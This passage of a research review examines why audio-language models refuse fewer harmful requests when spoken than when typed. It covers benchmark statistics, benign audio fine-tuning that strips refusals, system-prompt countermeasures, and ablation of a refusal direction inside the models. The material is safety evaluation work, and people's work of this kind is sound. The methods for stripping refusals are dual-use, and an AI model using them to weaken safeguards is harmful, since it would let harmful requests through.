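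The spoken and typed versions should contain the same words, including any instructions. If a model needs an instruction to answer speech, researchers can type the same instruction above the transcript. If a model can answer speech without one, they should also report results for speech alone, since that is closest to how people use a voice assistant.

If a model requires audio with every typed request, the request can be paired with a silent clip. Testing a few models that do not require audio, both with and without the clip, would show how much the silence matters. Using at least two voices for the spoken requests would guard against a result like Qwen2-Audio's, which doubled when the voice changed. Each request also needs several randomly sampled answers, with the rate per attempt as the main figure. The rate for any of five attempts is a useful addition if typed and spoken requests get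 the same number of tries.

A paired table with four rows and four columns would be enough to report the outcomes. The rows would sort the answers to typed requests into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers on the topic and irrelevant replies, and the columns would do the same for the spoken versions. From these 16 counts, a reader could calculate the gaps in refusals and in harmful answers, and see how many requests were refused when typed but got an irrelevant reply when spoken. Harmless requests in the same voice would separately test whether the model understands the speech.

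Most of these studies also used too few requests to detect small gaps reliably. If 10% of requests change outcome between text and speech, a study needs about 870 requests in total for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 percentage points. Sharing the models' answers, at least with other safety researchers, would let people apply a different judge later without rerunning the models.

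## Which kinds of harmful request lose most refusals

An overall spoken-typed gap can hide large differences between kinds of request. For example, a model might refuse both typed and spoken requests for hate speech, but refuse requests for help with fraud only when they are typed. Measuring these differences requires typed and spoken refusal rates for each category, from the same model and with the same wording. Most published breakdowns cover only speech or average over several conditions. The breakdowns in the studies covered so far do not support a ranking of harm categories by how many refusals speech removes.

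### Weak on text or weaker on speech

In a hypothetical example, a model gives harmful answers to 45% of typed misinformation requests and 50% of spoken ones, and to 2% of typed weapons requests and 25% of spoken ones. Speech raises the rate of harmful answers by 23 points for weapons but only 5 points for misinformation. The spoken rate is still twice as high for misinformation because the model already answers many of those requests when they are typed.

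A category that the model seldom refuses on text also has few refusals to lose, which keeps its gap small. The share of typed refusals lost corrects for this:

$$L = \frac{\text{requests refused when typed but not when spoken}}{\text{requests refused when typed}}$$

If a model refuses 10 of 50 typed requests in one category and loses 8 of those refusals when the requests are spoken, L is 80% but the gap is at most 16 points. If it refuses all 50 typed requests in another category and loses 10 of those refusals, L is 20% and the gap is 20 points. The two measures rank the categories in opposite orders, and the 80% is based on only ten requests.

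Savoldi and colleagues found that stereotypes drew the highest rates of controversial answers in RedVox. For example, models agreed with flattering generalisations about a nationality or made up anecdotes to support a claim about men. This probably reflects a weakness on text, because most RedVox entries are typed requests. The main results compare stereotypes with unsafe requests, and separately compare speech with text, but they don't compare speech with text for stereotypes alone.

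Even a combined breakdown would be hard to interpret, because the spoken and typed versions differ more in form for unsafe requests than for stereotypes, which are a statement followed by a question whether spoken or typed. If unsafe requests had the larger gap, the difference in wording could be the reason. Human annotators, like the judge, were also less consistent when "controversial" was a separate label. Their agreement (Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.65 with three labels and 0.78 when the researchers merged "controversial" with "unsafe".

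### Averages that include attacks

JALMBench has the most explicit results by topic. Peng and colleagues derived seven topics from OpenAI's usage policies, and two annotators sorted the 246 requests into them with an agreement (kappa) of 0.93. The harmful-answer rate was 41% for hate and harassment and considerably higher for misinformation. Peng and colleagues infer that models reject overt hate fairly well but miss subtler harms.

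However, these rates are averages over the plain spoken requests and eight kinds of attack. The average over all topics is 53.7%, while the plain requests alone average 21.5%. If the nine conditions count equally, a 20-point gap between two topics' plain rates would add only about 2 points to the gap between their combined averages.

The attacks must also account for most of the low figure for hate. Hate is 12.7 points below the overall average. If every model had handled every plain hate request safely, that would lower the topic's average by

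$$\frac{21.5}{9} = 2.4$$

points, which leaves at least 10 points for the attacks to explain. The 41% therefore mainly describes how well hate requests withstand attacks. It could coexist with a large spoken-typed gap for hate, or with none. Peng and colleagues themselves conclude elsewhere in the paper that topic has a limited effect.

Yang and colleagues present a heat map of seven FigStep categories for the four open audio models. They do not state, in the caption or the text, whether the rates are for typed or spoken questions, and they draw no conclusion about individual categories. The heat map also omits the language backbones, so readers cannot distinguish a gap between a model and its backbone from a gap between spoken and typed questions.

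Ceccatelli and colleagues break down the SpeechJBB results by model and language, not by type of harm. The harmless counterparts to the harmful requests would help in comparing types, because they could reveal a model that refuses a whole topic, such as anything that mentions explosives.

In Aloufi and colleagues' study, 21% of Qwen2-Audio's answers to spoken requests about drugs were risky or harmful, compared with 11.4% of its answers overall. This result also has no typed comparison, so the model may be more prone to unsafe answers about drugs whether requests are spoken or typed.

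### Categories with the same name

If the same kind of harm ranked highest in several studies, that would be some evidence even without rates for typed requests. The table matches the categories of four test sets by name, so some matches are loose. A dash means the set has no separate category for that theme.

| Theme | FigStep, as used by Yang and colleagues | JALMBench | RedVox | SpeechJBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
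| Hate and prejudice | Hate speech | Hate and harassment | Stereotypes | Harassment and discrimination |
| Violence and injury | Physical harm | Physical harm | Weapons; self-harm | Physical harm |
| Deception | Fraud | Misinformation | – | Fraud; disinformation |
| Sexual content | Pornography | Inappropriate content | Sexual content | Sexual and adult content |
| Other crime | Illegal activities | Illegal acts | Crime; drugs | – |
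| Hacking | Malware | – | – | Malware and hacking |
| Privacy | Privacy | – | – | Privacy |

JALMBench also has "high-risk use" and "safety circumvention", which have no clear counterpart elsewhere. SpeechJBB also includes expert advice.

Categories with the same name can contain quite different requests. For physical harm, the example from Yang and colleagues concerns self-harm, while the one in SpeechJBB concerns explosives. RedVox separates weapons from self-harm, which is useful because the two call for different safe answers. Its definition of the self-harm category includes answers that fail to direct a person to help, so a bare refusal may be inadequate there even though it is a good answer to a request about weapons. A study that counts refusal phrases would score both refusals the same.

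These studies show no consistent ranking of request types. Hate has the most results to compare, and they seem to conflict, with a low harmful-answer rate in JALMBench and many controversial answers in RedVox. Much of this difference comes from the requests. JALMBench asks models to produce hateful material, which they have probably often learned to refuse, whereas RedVox asks whether a generalisation is true, and a model can go wrong simply by agreeing. The high figure for drugs in Aloufi and colleagues' study cannot be checked against the other studies, because JALMBench has no drugs category and Yang and colleagues' illegal-activities category, whose example concerns drugs, also covers other crimes.

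### How much of a difference could be chance

Dividing a test set into categories leaves few requests in each. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error with n requests is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

and the margin for the difference between two categories of that size is 1.4 times as large. The table applies this to single answers from one model. The RedVox figures assume that a quarter of the released unsafe entries are spoken and that the five risk categories are equally large.

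| Test set | Requests per category | Margin for one category (points) | Margin for a difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloufi and colleagues, if categories are equal | 100 | ±10 | ±14 |
| FigStep, as used by Yang and colleagues | 50 | ±14 | ±20 |
| RedVox, spoken, English | about 47 | ±14 | ±20 |
| JALMBench | 33–37 | ±17 | ±23 |
| RedVox, spoken, Spanish | about 11 | ±30 | ±42 |
| SpeechJBB | 10 | ±31 | ±44 |

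The margins of error shrink as rates move away from 50%. With 50 questions and a rate near 10%, the margin is about 8 points for one category and 12 points for the difference between two rates.

These margins are for two categories that a researcher chose in advance. Picking the highest and lowest of several categories after seeing the results makes chance differences look larger. If seven categories of 50 questions each all had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates would still be 19 points apart on average, and more than 29 points apart one time in 20. A heat map with seven categories will therefore seem to show a clear pattern even where none exists.

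Asking each question several times helps, though by less than the number of answers suggests. Answers to the same question tend to agree. If ρ is the correlation between them, n questions with k answers each are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

questions with one answer each. Yang and colleagues collected 15 answers per question over three runs. Qwen2-Audio's overall rates on speech, 28.11% per attempt and 56.67% per question, imply a ρ of about 0.39 if the risk follows a beta distribution across questions. The 750 answers in a category are then worth about 116 independent ones, and the margin for a per-attempt rate near 50% falls from 14 points to 9. Two categories would still have to differ by about 13 points.

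Translations raise the same problem. Ceccatelli and colleagues report 95% intervals for their harmful-answer rates, which is unusual in this literature. Voxtral's rate over five languages is 46.8%, with an interval from 42.5% to 51.2%. That interval treats the 500 answers as independent, but they come from 100 requests, each in five languages. If Voxtral responded to each request the same way in every language, the margin would be nearly 10 points instead of about 4. The true margin for this set of languages is somewhere between the two.

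Few of the published differences between topics include enough detail to test. The one most likely to be real is JALMBench's lower average attack success rate for hate requests, which is about 15 points below the average of about 56% for the other six topics. Rates vary widely between requests on the same topic, and one hate request averages only 18%. But even if the standard deviation between requests were 20 points, the margin of error for the 15-point difference would be about 7 points. Attacks do seem to succeed less often with hate requests than with the rest, but this is little evidence about plain speech.

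The result for drugs is less certain. If all 14 of Aloufi and colleagues' categories had the same true rate of 11.4%, the highest observed rate would still average about 17% by chance, and it would be at least 21% in roughly 5% to 10% of cases.

A comparison of gaps is less precise still. The standard error of the gap in one category is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}},$$

where g is the gap and d the share of requests whose outcome changes between text and speech. Qwen2-Audio's per-question gap with the typed instruction was 28 points. If 40% of the outcomes changed, the gap in a category of 50 questions would have a margin of 16 points, and two categories' gaps would need to differ by about 22 points. A category with a gap of 18 points and one with a gap of 38 would be statistically indistinguishable.

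### What could be learned from existing tests

When a model loses nearly all its refusals, the totals show that the loss is broad. In Chen and colleagues' test, LLaMA-Omni failed to refuse 8 of the 520 AdvBench requests when they were typed and refused only 59 when they were spoken. Take any kind of request that makes up a quarter of the set, or 130 requests. The model refused at least 122 of them on text and at most 59 on speech, so it lost at least

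$$\frac{122-59}{130} = 48\%$$

of them, whichever kind it was. Smaller categories could have escaped, but no large one did.

Some models give too few harmful answers to support a ranking of topics. In JALMBench, Qwen2-Audio gave 17 harmful answers to typed requests and 18 to spoken ones across seven topics, or about two and a half per topic in each form.

Peng and colleagues include a topic label for each request in their published data, so anyone can rerun the typed and spoken versions and calculate the gap for each topic. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 would be the best models to test because they have the largest gaps. Even for LLaMA-Omni, if 55% of outcomes changed between the typed and spoken versions, the gap for a topic of 35 requests would have a margin of error of about 18 points, and the difference between two topics would have one of about 26. The test could identify a topic where speech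 barely changes refusals, but it could not rank all seven topics.

A finer comparison needs more requests. If the average gap is 15 points and 30% of outcomes change, a study would need about 190 requests per category, or roughly 1,350 for seven categories, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two categories' gaps. That is more than five times the size of JALMBench's set of plain requests, and correcting for comparisons between many pairs of categories would raise the number further.

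## Training on harmless audio and the loss of refusals

Among the released models, DiVA and LLaMA-Omni come closest to a controlled comparison because they share a speech encoder and have similar Llama backbones. DiVA refused 98% of the spoken AdvBench requests, and LLaMA-Omni refused 11%. Neither model's developers describe training it on harmful requests, but they taught the two models to handle speech in very different ways.

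### Two ways of teaching Llama to listen

Held, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, trained DiVA without any written answers. Each training example was a recording and its transcript. Llama 3 stayed frozen, and the training adjusted the audio side so that Llama would respond to the recording as it responds to the transcript. Two losses measure the mismatch:

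$$L_{\text{in}}=\sum_{n}\lVert t^{\text{text}}_n-t^{\text{audio}}_{Q-N+n}\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{out}}=\lVert h^{\text{text}}-h^{\text{audio}}\rVert_2$$

The first compares the vectors for the transcript's N tokens with the last N of the connector's Q vectors. The second compares h, Llama's final internal state just before it writes the first word of its answer. Llama's output layer is frozen too, so if h is the same for speech and text, each possible first word has the same probability in both cases. Refusals usually begin with an apology or a statement of inability, so a close match in h probably transfers much of the refusal behaviour.

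DiVA copied Llama's habits, including bad ones. When asked whether a recording was humorous or sarcastic, it answered yes more than 90% of the time, because Llama 3 will give reasons why almost any text is funny. Like Llama, it also tended to write Chinese and Japanese translations in the Latin alphabet. It may also have inherited Llama's refusals of harmful requests, but Held and colleagues report no safety test in the main paper. They also trained versions with only one of the two losses. The version with only the input loss often gave incoherent answers. With only the output loss, the model answered questions well but ignored typed instructions, and its translations were in the requested language 1.4% of the time instead of 74%. Testing these versions on harmful requests would show which loss preserves the refusals.

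LLaMA-Omni had no such link to the text model's behaviour. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-Omni*, trained the connector and Llama 3.1 together to produce a given written answer to each spoken instruction. The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning, where S stands for the speech vectors and y for the words of the answer:

$$L=-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid S,\, y_{<i})$$

About 50,000 of the 200,000 instructions came from Alpaca, which covers a wide range of topics, and 150,000 were opening questions from UltraChat, mostly about the world. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rewrote these written instructions to sound spoken, with fillers such as "um", and then wrote short answers.

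Fang and colleagues do not report how many of these answers were refusals, and in describing how they built the data they mention neither harmful instructions nor a filter for refusals. A chat model that declines harmful requests wrote the answers, so any harmful instructions in the source collections probably got refusals. Even one refusal per thousand answers would make 200 examples. But questions about the world rarely give a model reason to refuse. Searching the answers for refusal phrases would be an easy way to count the refusals.

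A lack of harmful requests cannot be the whole explanation, because DiVA's training probably contained hardly any either. Its recordings were sentences that volunteers read aloud for CommonVoice, a public speech collection. The training recipes also differ in several other ways:

| | DiVA | LLaMA-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Language backbone during speech training | Frozen | Trained |
| Connector | Q-Former that starts from Whisper's decoder | Two-layer feed-forward network |
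| Recordings | About 3,500 hours of people reading text | 418 hours of synthesised instructions |
| Training target | Llama's own response to the transcript | Answers written by a larger Llama model |

The training target is the most plausible cause. LLaMA-Omni's loss depends only on how well the model answers its training instructions. If nearly all of those are harmless, the model can reach a low loss without learning to treat a harmful spoken request as Llama would treat the typed one. DiVA's loss rises whenever Llama responds differently to the spoken and typed versions of a sentence, whatever its topic.

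Freezing the backbone may also have helped, although LLaMA-Omni kept its typed refusals after its backbone was retrained. Peng and colleagues measured harmful-answer rates on spoken requests of 7.7% for DiVA, 13.0% for Freeze-Omni (another model with a frozen backbone) and 58.9% for LLaMA-Omni. These rates fit the idea that freezing protects refusals, but Freeze-Omni has a different backbone and connector too.

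### Do discrete tokens protect refusals?

Peng and colleagues emphasise the form of the speech input more. They favour discrete speech tokens and training on mixed speech and text sequences, and their results allow a rough test of this approach. The table groups eight open models by input type and shows their harmful-answer rates in percent and the gap between spoken and typed requests in percentage points.

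| Model | Speech input | Typed | Spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete | 18.7 | 19.5 or 26.4 | 0.8 or 7.7 |
| SpeechGPT | Discrete | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| SALMONN-13B | Continuous | 38.2 | 38.6 | 0.4 |
| DiVA | Continuous | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous | 12.6 | 41.5 | 28.9 |
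| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6 | 58.9 | 49.3 |

The two models with large positive gaps both use continuous features rather than discrete tokens. This support is limited, because SpeechGPT and Spirit LM handle audio poorly, which leaves GLM-4-Voice as the only informative model with discrete tokens. Its small gap could come from the mixed training sequences instead of the tokens. DiVA and Qwen2-Audio use continuous features and have gaps as small or smaller, and both give fewer harmful answers to speech than GLM-4-Voice does. Across all the open models that Peng and colleagues tested, the average harmful-answer rate on speech was 25% for the three with discrete tokens and 26% for the seven with continuous features.

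The range within the continuous group, from 7% to 59%, is far wider than the difference between the groups. Training seems to matter more than the choice between tokens and features, though a fair test would train the same backbone on the same recordings in both forms.

### Fine-tuning on harmless questions

The models in these comparisons differ in so many ways that the cause remains uncertain. A better approach is to take a model that already refuses spoken requests, train it further on harmless audio and test it again. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who also tested AdvBench in six languages, did this with Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026).

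Their main training set was SD-QA, 6,083 short factual questions recorded by speakers from 11 English accent regions, with answers as brief as a year or a name. They froze each model's audio encoder and updated the language model through small add-on weights (LoRA). Some training runs used a random quarter, half or three quarters of the recordings. For others, they chose subsets of the same sizes whose recordings resembled harmful requests in wording, sound or a model's internal representation. The chosen questions were still harmless, and a person reading them would not notice anything unusual.

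For the test, a speech synthesiser read the 520 AdvBench requests and 939 requests from SafetyBench, a broader set that includes misinformation and discrimination. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful answers, labelled the responses. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random quarter | Random half | Random three quarters | Highest with selected data |
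|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 | 87.12 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 | 32.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 | 37.69 |

The 87.12% in the paper's abstract comes from a single setting, in which Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 453 of the 520 requests after training on a selected quarter of SD-QA. After training on a random quarter, it gave harmful answers to only 28. On SafetyBench, the same selected data raised Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 14.16% to 26.30%, a much smaller change.

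The results for random data are more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, because few developers would select recordings that resemble harmful requests. Averaged over the three sizes, random data raised the AdvBench rate by 9 to 11 points in each model. This is a serious increase for a model such as Qwen2.5-Omni, which gave one harmful answer before fine-tuning. General damage to the models does not explain the increase. When Roh and colleagues checked three of the more harmful versions, accuracy on spoken reasoning questions fell by 5.3 points for Kimi-Audio and 4.0 points for Audio Flamingo 3, and rose slightly for Qwen2.5-Omni.

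The effect of selecting the data is less clear. Data selected with each model's own audio encoder led to higher AdvBench rates than random data in seven of nine comparisons, but two of those differences were under one point. On SafetyBench, it led to higher rates in only three of nine. The examples in the paper's appendix measure similarity to AdvBench requests, which may be why the effect is stronger on AdvBench.

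Individual results also vary widely. Kimi-Audio's rate fell slightly after training on a random half of the data but rose by 28 points after training on three quarters. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the quarter of the data that had produced a rate of 87.12%, the rate after training was 0.96%. With traffic noise it was 18.46%. The questions were the same in all three cases. They suggest that café noise makes the recordings sound less like the synthetic voice of the harmful requests. They may be right, but the tables have only one figure per setting, so chance differences between training runs could also have contributed. Repeating a few settings with different random seeds would have helped show whether they did.

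Other training data had milder effects on some models. Qwen2.5-Omni's AdvBench rate stayed below 2% after training on two other question sets, but Kimi-Audio's reached 71.15% after training on one of them. Training on data with written-out reasoning changed the AdvBench rates of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni by less than one point. Roh and colleagues think the reasoning allows a model to identify the harm and correct its response, and they show an example in which Qwen2.5-Omni does so. The reasoning set also has different recordings and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

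### Did the models lose refusals or learn to answer?

A rise in harmful answers can mean that a model has stopped refusing or that it has become better at answering speech. This matters most for Audio Flamingo 3. In an earlier comparison of voice models, it refused 48.7% of the spoken AdvBench requests. Roh and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 7.69% before fine-tuning. If both figures held in the same run, about 44% of its replies would be neither refusals nor harmful answers. In SpeechJBB, the model tended to describe recordings instead of answering them. Training on a few thousand spoken questions with direct answers could teach it to reply properly, and it would then give harmful answers to some requests that it had handled safely by accident.

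This explanation can account for few of the new harmful answers from the other two models. According to their developers, Kimi-Audio refused all the spoken AdvBench requests and Qwen2.5-Omni refused all but three, so nearly every new harmful answer must have replaced a refusal.

Roh and colleagues then compared training on audio with training on transcripts of the same selected questions. The two models they could test this way moved in opposite directions. With a quarter of the data, Audio Flamingo 3's harmful-answer rate on spoken AdvBench rose from 7.69% to 20.19% after training on audio but fell to 2.12% after training on text. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose from 0.19% to 9.42% with audio and to 16.35% with text. (Kimi-Audio's public training code requires audio.)

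They attribute this to the connectors. In their account, Audio Flamingo 3's connector compresses speech into a region of the language model's input space far from typed text, so training on one has little effect on refusals of the other. Qwen2.5-Omni's connector passes speech through with little change, so text training also affects refusals of spoken requests. The explanation fits both models, but it is hard to rule out other explanations with only two models, and it does not obviously predict that text training would make Audio Flamingo 3 safer on speech than before. Part of the difference for Audio Flamingo 3 may again be that audio training, unlike text training, taught it to answer spoken questions.

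### What the internal measurements support

The encoder was frozen, so a given recording produced the same encoder output before and after fine-tuning. The change in answers must therefore have come from the language model. Roh and colleagues looked for this change along a refusal direction, which in their study separates the internal states for requests that got a harmful answer from those for the rest. In both models they examined, the signal along this direction normally rises sharply in the last third of the language model's 28 layers.

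Fine-tuning on audio reduced the value near the end of the network in both models. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on a quarter of the data as audio lowered it from about 186 to 34, and the share of harmful answers rose to 20.19%. After training on three quarters, the value was 8 and the share of harmful answers was 32.12%. Training on a quarter of the data as text left the value almost unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the value fell from about 310 to 37 with audio and to 42 with text.

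The signal only loosely predicts behaviour. It fell by 88% in Qwen2.5-Omni after audio training, but the model still gave no harmful answer to about 91% of the requests. At this setting, the remaining signal was slightly stronger after text training than after audio training, even though harmful answers were more common after text training. Roh and colleagues nevertheless describe text training as suppressing the signal more deeply.

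The direction is also uncertain. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni gave only one harmful answer in 520, so its direction depends on how that one request differs from the others. Audio Flamingo 3 gave 40 harmful answers, but the researchers counted the other 480 as refusals, and many of those were probably irrelevant replies.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful content but no longer refuse it. The frozen encoder shows only that the information needed to detect harm still reaches the language model. The study did not measure whether the language model uses that information to recognise harm. Asking the fine-tuned models what each speaker wanted and whether it could hurt anyone, as Han and colleagues did for smart glasses, would test this directly.

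### Two countermeasures

If resemblance to harmful requests makes training data risky, a developer could keep only the recordings that resemble them least. With Audio Flamingo 3, rates fell below their starting points in all 12 combinations of selection method, subset size and benchmark. With Kimi-Audio, the approach worked on AdvBench when the researchers judged resemblance by wording, with rates between 0.19% and 3.27%, but when they judged it by sound, one subset still raised the rate to 21.54%.

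Qwen2.5-Omni got worse on AdvBench in all six settings, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. Most of its SafetyBench rates rose from 3.41% to between 17% and 21%. The two low exceptions, 6.54% and 1.73%, may be copying errors, because they match the AdvBench figures for the same settings and do not correspond to any whole number of SafetyBench's 939 requests. The abstract's claim that this method reduces harmful answers to nearly zero is therefore too strong.

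The second countermeasure is a system prompt that tells the fine-tuned model to decline harmful requests and explain why. The table shows harmful-answer rates without and with the prompt, in percent.

| Fine-tuned model | AdvBench | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58 → 0.00 | 17.78 → 0.43 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42 → 0.00 | 21.41 → 5.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09 → 0.58 | 24.92 → 5.92 |

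A paragraph of text produced these large improvements. Roh and colleagues describe the tested versions as the ones with the highest harmful-answer rates, but each model had a higher AdvBench rate in another setting, including the 87.12% for Kimi-Audio. They also do not report how the models answered harmless requests with the prompt in place. A model that refused everything would score just as well, so the result does not show that the models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

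### From fine-tuning to released models

The experiment shows that training on harmless audio can remove refusals of harmful spoken requests, at least in Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. This makes it more plausible that training on 200,000 spoken instructions had a similar effect on LLaMA-Omni. However, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni could already refuse spoken requests and lost some of that ability, whereas LLaMA-Omni started from a text model that had never received speech. It may never have refused spoken requests reliably.

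Roh and colleagues also tested harmful requests only as speech, so they did not measure the gap between spoken and typed requests. They state that standard tests on text cannot detect the damage, but to show this they would have needed to test a typed version of AdvBench. Training on text damaged Qwen2.5-Omni more than training on audio did, so its refusals of typed requests may well have fallen too. That would differ from LLaMA-Omni, which refused typed requests as often as its backbone did.

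Training on harmless speech does not always reduce refusals. DiVA kept nearly all of its refusals, and a model built on Qwen2.5-1.5B refused more spoken requests as its speech training continued. To predict the effect, a developer would need to know the training target and which parts of the model the training changes, as well as whether the recordings are harmless.

LLaMA-Omni would be a good model for separating these causes. A researcher could keep its encoder, connector and recordings and change one thing at a time, first freezing Llama's weights, then replacing the written answers with Llama 3.1's own, then adding spoken harmful requests paired with refusals. The original training took Fang and colleagues about 65 hours on four graphics cards, so a university group could train each version several times.

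## Where in the model the refusal of speech depends

An audio-language model's refusal of a spoken request could depend on its speech encoder, its connector or the language model they feed into. To find out which, early studies plotted the model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer as it processes a request. A newer study changes these vectors and measures how much the refusal weakens.

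### Plots of harmful and harmless requests

Yang and colleagues recorded the last layer's activations at the end of each of their 350 harmful questions, just before the model starts its answer. They did the same for 350 harmless counterparts written by GPT-4 Turbo, which might turn a question about committing a crime into one about preventing it. They then plotted the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that mostly keeps close neighbours close.

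In Qwen-Audio, typed harmful and harmless questions form separate groups, but spoken ones are mixed together. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless questions stay separate in both forms, with a narrower boundary for speech. In SALMONN and its backbone, they are mixed throughout.

Peng and colleagues made similar plots for three models. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests separate when typed but fall into one cluster when spoken. Qwen2-Audio again separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and in GLM-4-Voice the typed and spoken requests overlap. The plots match the models' behaviour well, since LLaMA-Omni gives far more harmful answers to speech than to text and Qwen2-Audio does not.

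This match is less informative than it looks, because the plots largely restate how the models behave. The last layer's activation at the end of a request determines the first word of the answer, so the activations for harmful and harmless requests have to differ if the model is about to apologise for the former and comply with the latter. If it is about to answer both in the same way, the activations can overlap even if an earlier layer separated them.

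The maps can also mislead, because t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between groups. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted several layers of Qwen2-Audio for FigStep questions, using the same typed instruction as Yang and colleagues but a different synthesiser and different harmless counterparts. Spoken harmful and harmless questions were separate at every plotted layer, while typed ones overlapped in the early layers and separated only in later ones. Speech therefore looks better separated than text in this study, but less well separated in the other. Separation in the earliest layers may reflect wording or sound more than harm.

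Even a real separation between harmful and harmless requests inside the model would not show that the separation affects its answers. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that the middle and late layers of Qwen2-Audio still distinguished disguised harmful requests from harmless ones when the model gave harmful answers to the disguised ones.

### One direction for text and speech

In many text models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the activations, which researchers can estimate by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated this difference for typed and for spoken requests in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, using harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones. The typed and spoken differences had almost the same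 direction (a cosine similarity of 0.974, where 1 means identical) and almost the same size. The model refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in either form.

The model refused fewer requests (83.7%) when they were split between text and speech. Across all split requests, including those with images or video, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was only 45% to 72% as large as for text. This might help explain why Qwen2-Audio, a different model, refused far fewer requests when Yang and colleagues added a typed instruction to the recording.

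These measurements are still correlations. To find out whether refusal depends on the direction, a researcher has to remove it and see what changes.

### Removing the direction at one place at a time

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested five models on 588 harmful requests in 14 categories, 498 of them from AdvBench and the rest from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They paired each request with a harmless one from the same field. For example, they paired a request for malware with one about how security staff contain it. They used a synthesiser to turn all the requests into speech.

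For each layer ℓ that they tested, they calculated the direction

$$r^{(\ell)}=\frac{\mu_H^{(\ell)}-\mu_B^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \mu_H^{(\ell)}-\mu_B^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

Here μ_H is the average activation for harmful requests and μ_B the average for harmless ones, both at the last position before the answer. Dividing their difference by its length leaves only its direction, r. The part of the activations along r was then removed, at one layer per run, to measure how far the model's lean towards refusing fell.

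They measured this lean from the first word of the answer, by comparing refusal openers such as "I'm sorry" with compliance openers such as "Sure". If z_t is the score that the model gives to a possible first token t, R the set of refusal openers and C the set of compliance openers, the margin is

$$G=\log\sum_{t\in R}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in C}e^{z_t}$$

The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal openers' total probability to that of the compliance openers. A margin of 0 means that both are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. The openers suit Qwen2.5-Omni well because all 300 refusals that Foo and Lee had saved from this model began with "I'm", and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I".

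For the main results, they calculated the direction on ten categories and tested it on the other four, which contained 238 pairs, to guard against a direction that only fits the topics it came from. For harmful spoken requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers, the table gives the average change in G and the factor by which the ratio falls.

| Where the direction is removed | Change in G | Ratio falls by a factor of |
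|---|---|---|
| Audio interface, one direction | −0.013 | 1.01 |
| Audio interface, 16 directions together | −0.14 | 1.15 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | 12 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | 1,200 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | 9,800 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | 230 |

With the direction intact, the average margin was 6.85, so the refusal openers were typically about 940 times as likely as the compliance openers. Removing the direction at layer 16 brought the margin to −0.25, slightly in favour of compliance. Removing random directions changed it by no more than 0.02 at any of the tested places. Removing the direction lowered the margin across a broad band of layers, and at layer 26 the drop was still about half its maximum.

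Adding the layer-16 direction to harmless requests had the opposite effect, raising their margin by 7.24. This casts doubt on how Lin and colleagues interpret one of their results. They added two directions computed from speech to the activations of Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio to increase refusals, but the models gave more harmful answers. They conclude that activations from speech are unsuitable for this purpose. However, they defined one of the directions as harmless minus harmful, so adding it moves a harmful request towards the harmless ones, and Foo and Lee's results would predict fewer refusals. The other direction, from answered to refused requests, should have increased refusals, and its failure to do so remains unexplained.

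### What the text direction shows

Foo and Lee also gave the language model the same requests as text, bypassing the speech encoder and connector, and calculated the direction again. Removing this text direction at layer 16 while the model processed speech had 0.99 times the effect of removing the direction calculated from speech. Removing the speech direction while the model processed text had 0.73 times the effect of removing the text direction. Refusals of typed and spoken requests therefore depend largely on the same direction in this model.

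Foo and Lee found a cosine similarity of 0.76 between the two directions, well below the 0.974 that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. The choice of harmless requests may explain the lower figure. Foo and Lee took theirs from the same field as each harmful request, which removes a difference in topic that could otherwise dominate both directions and make them look alike.

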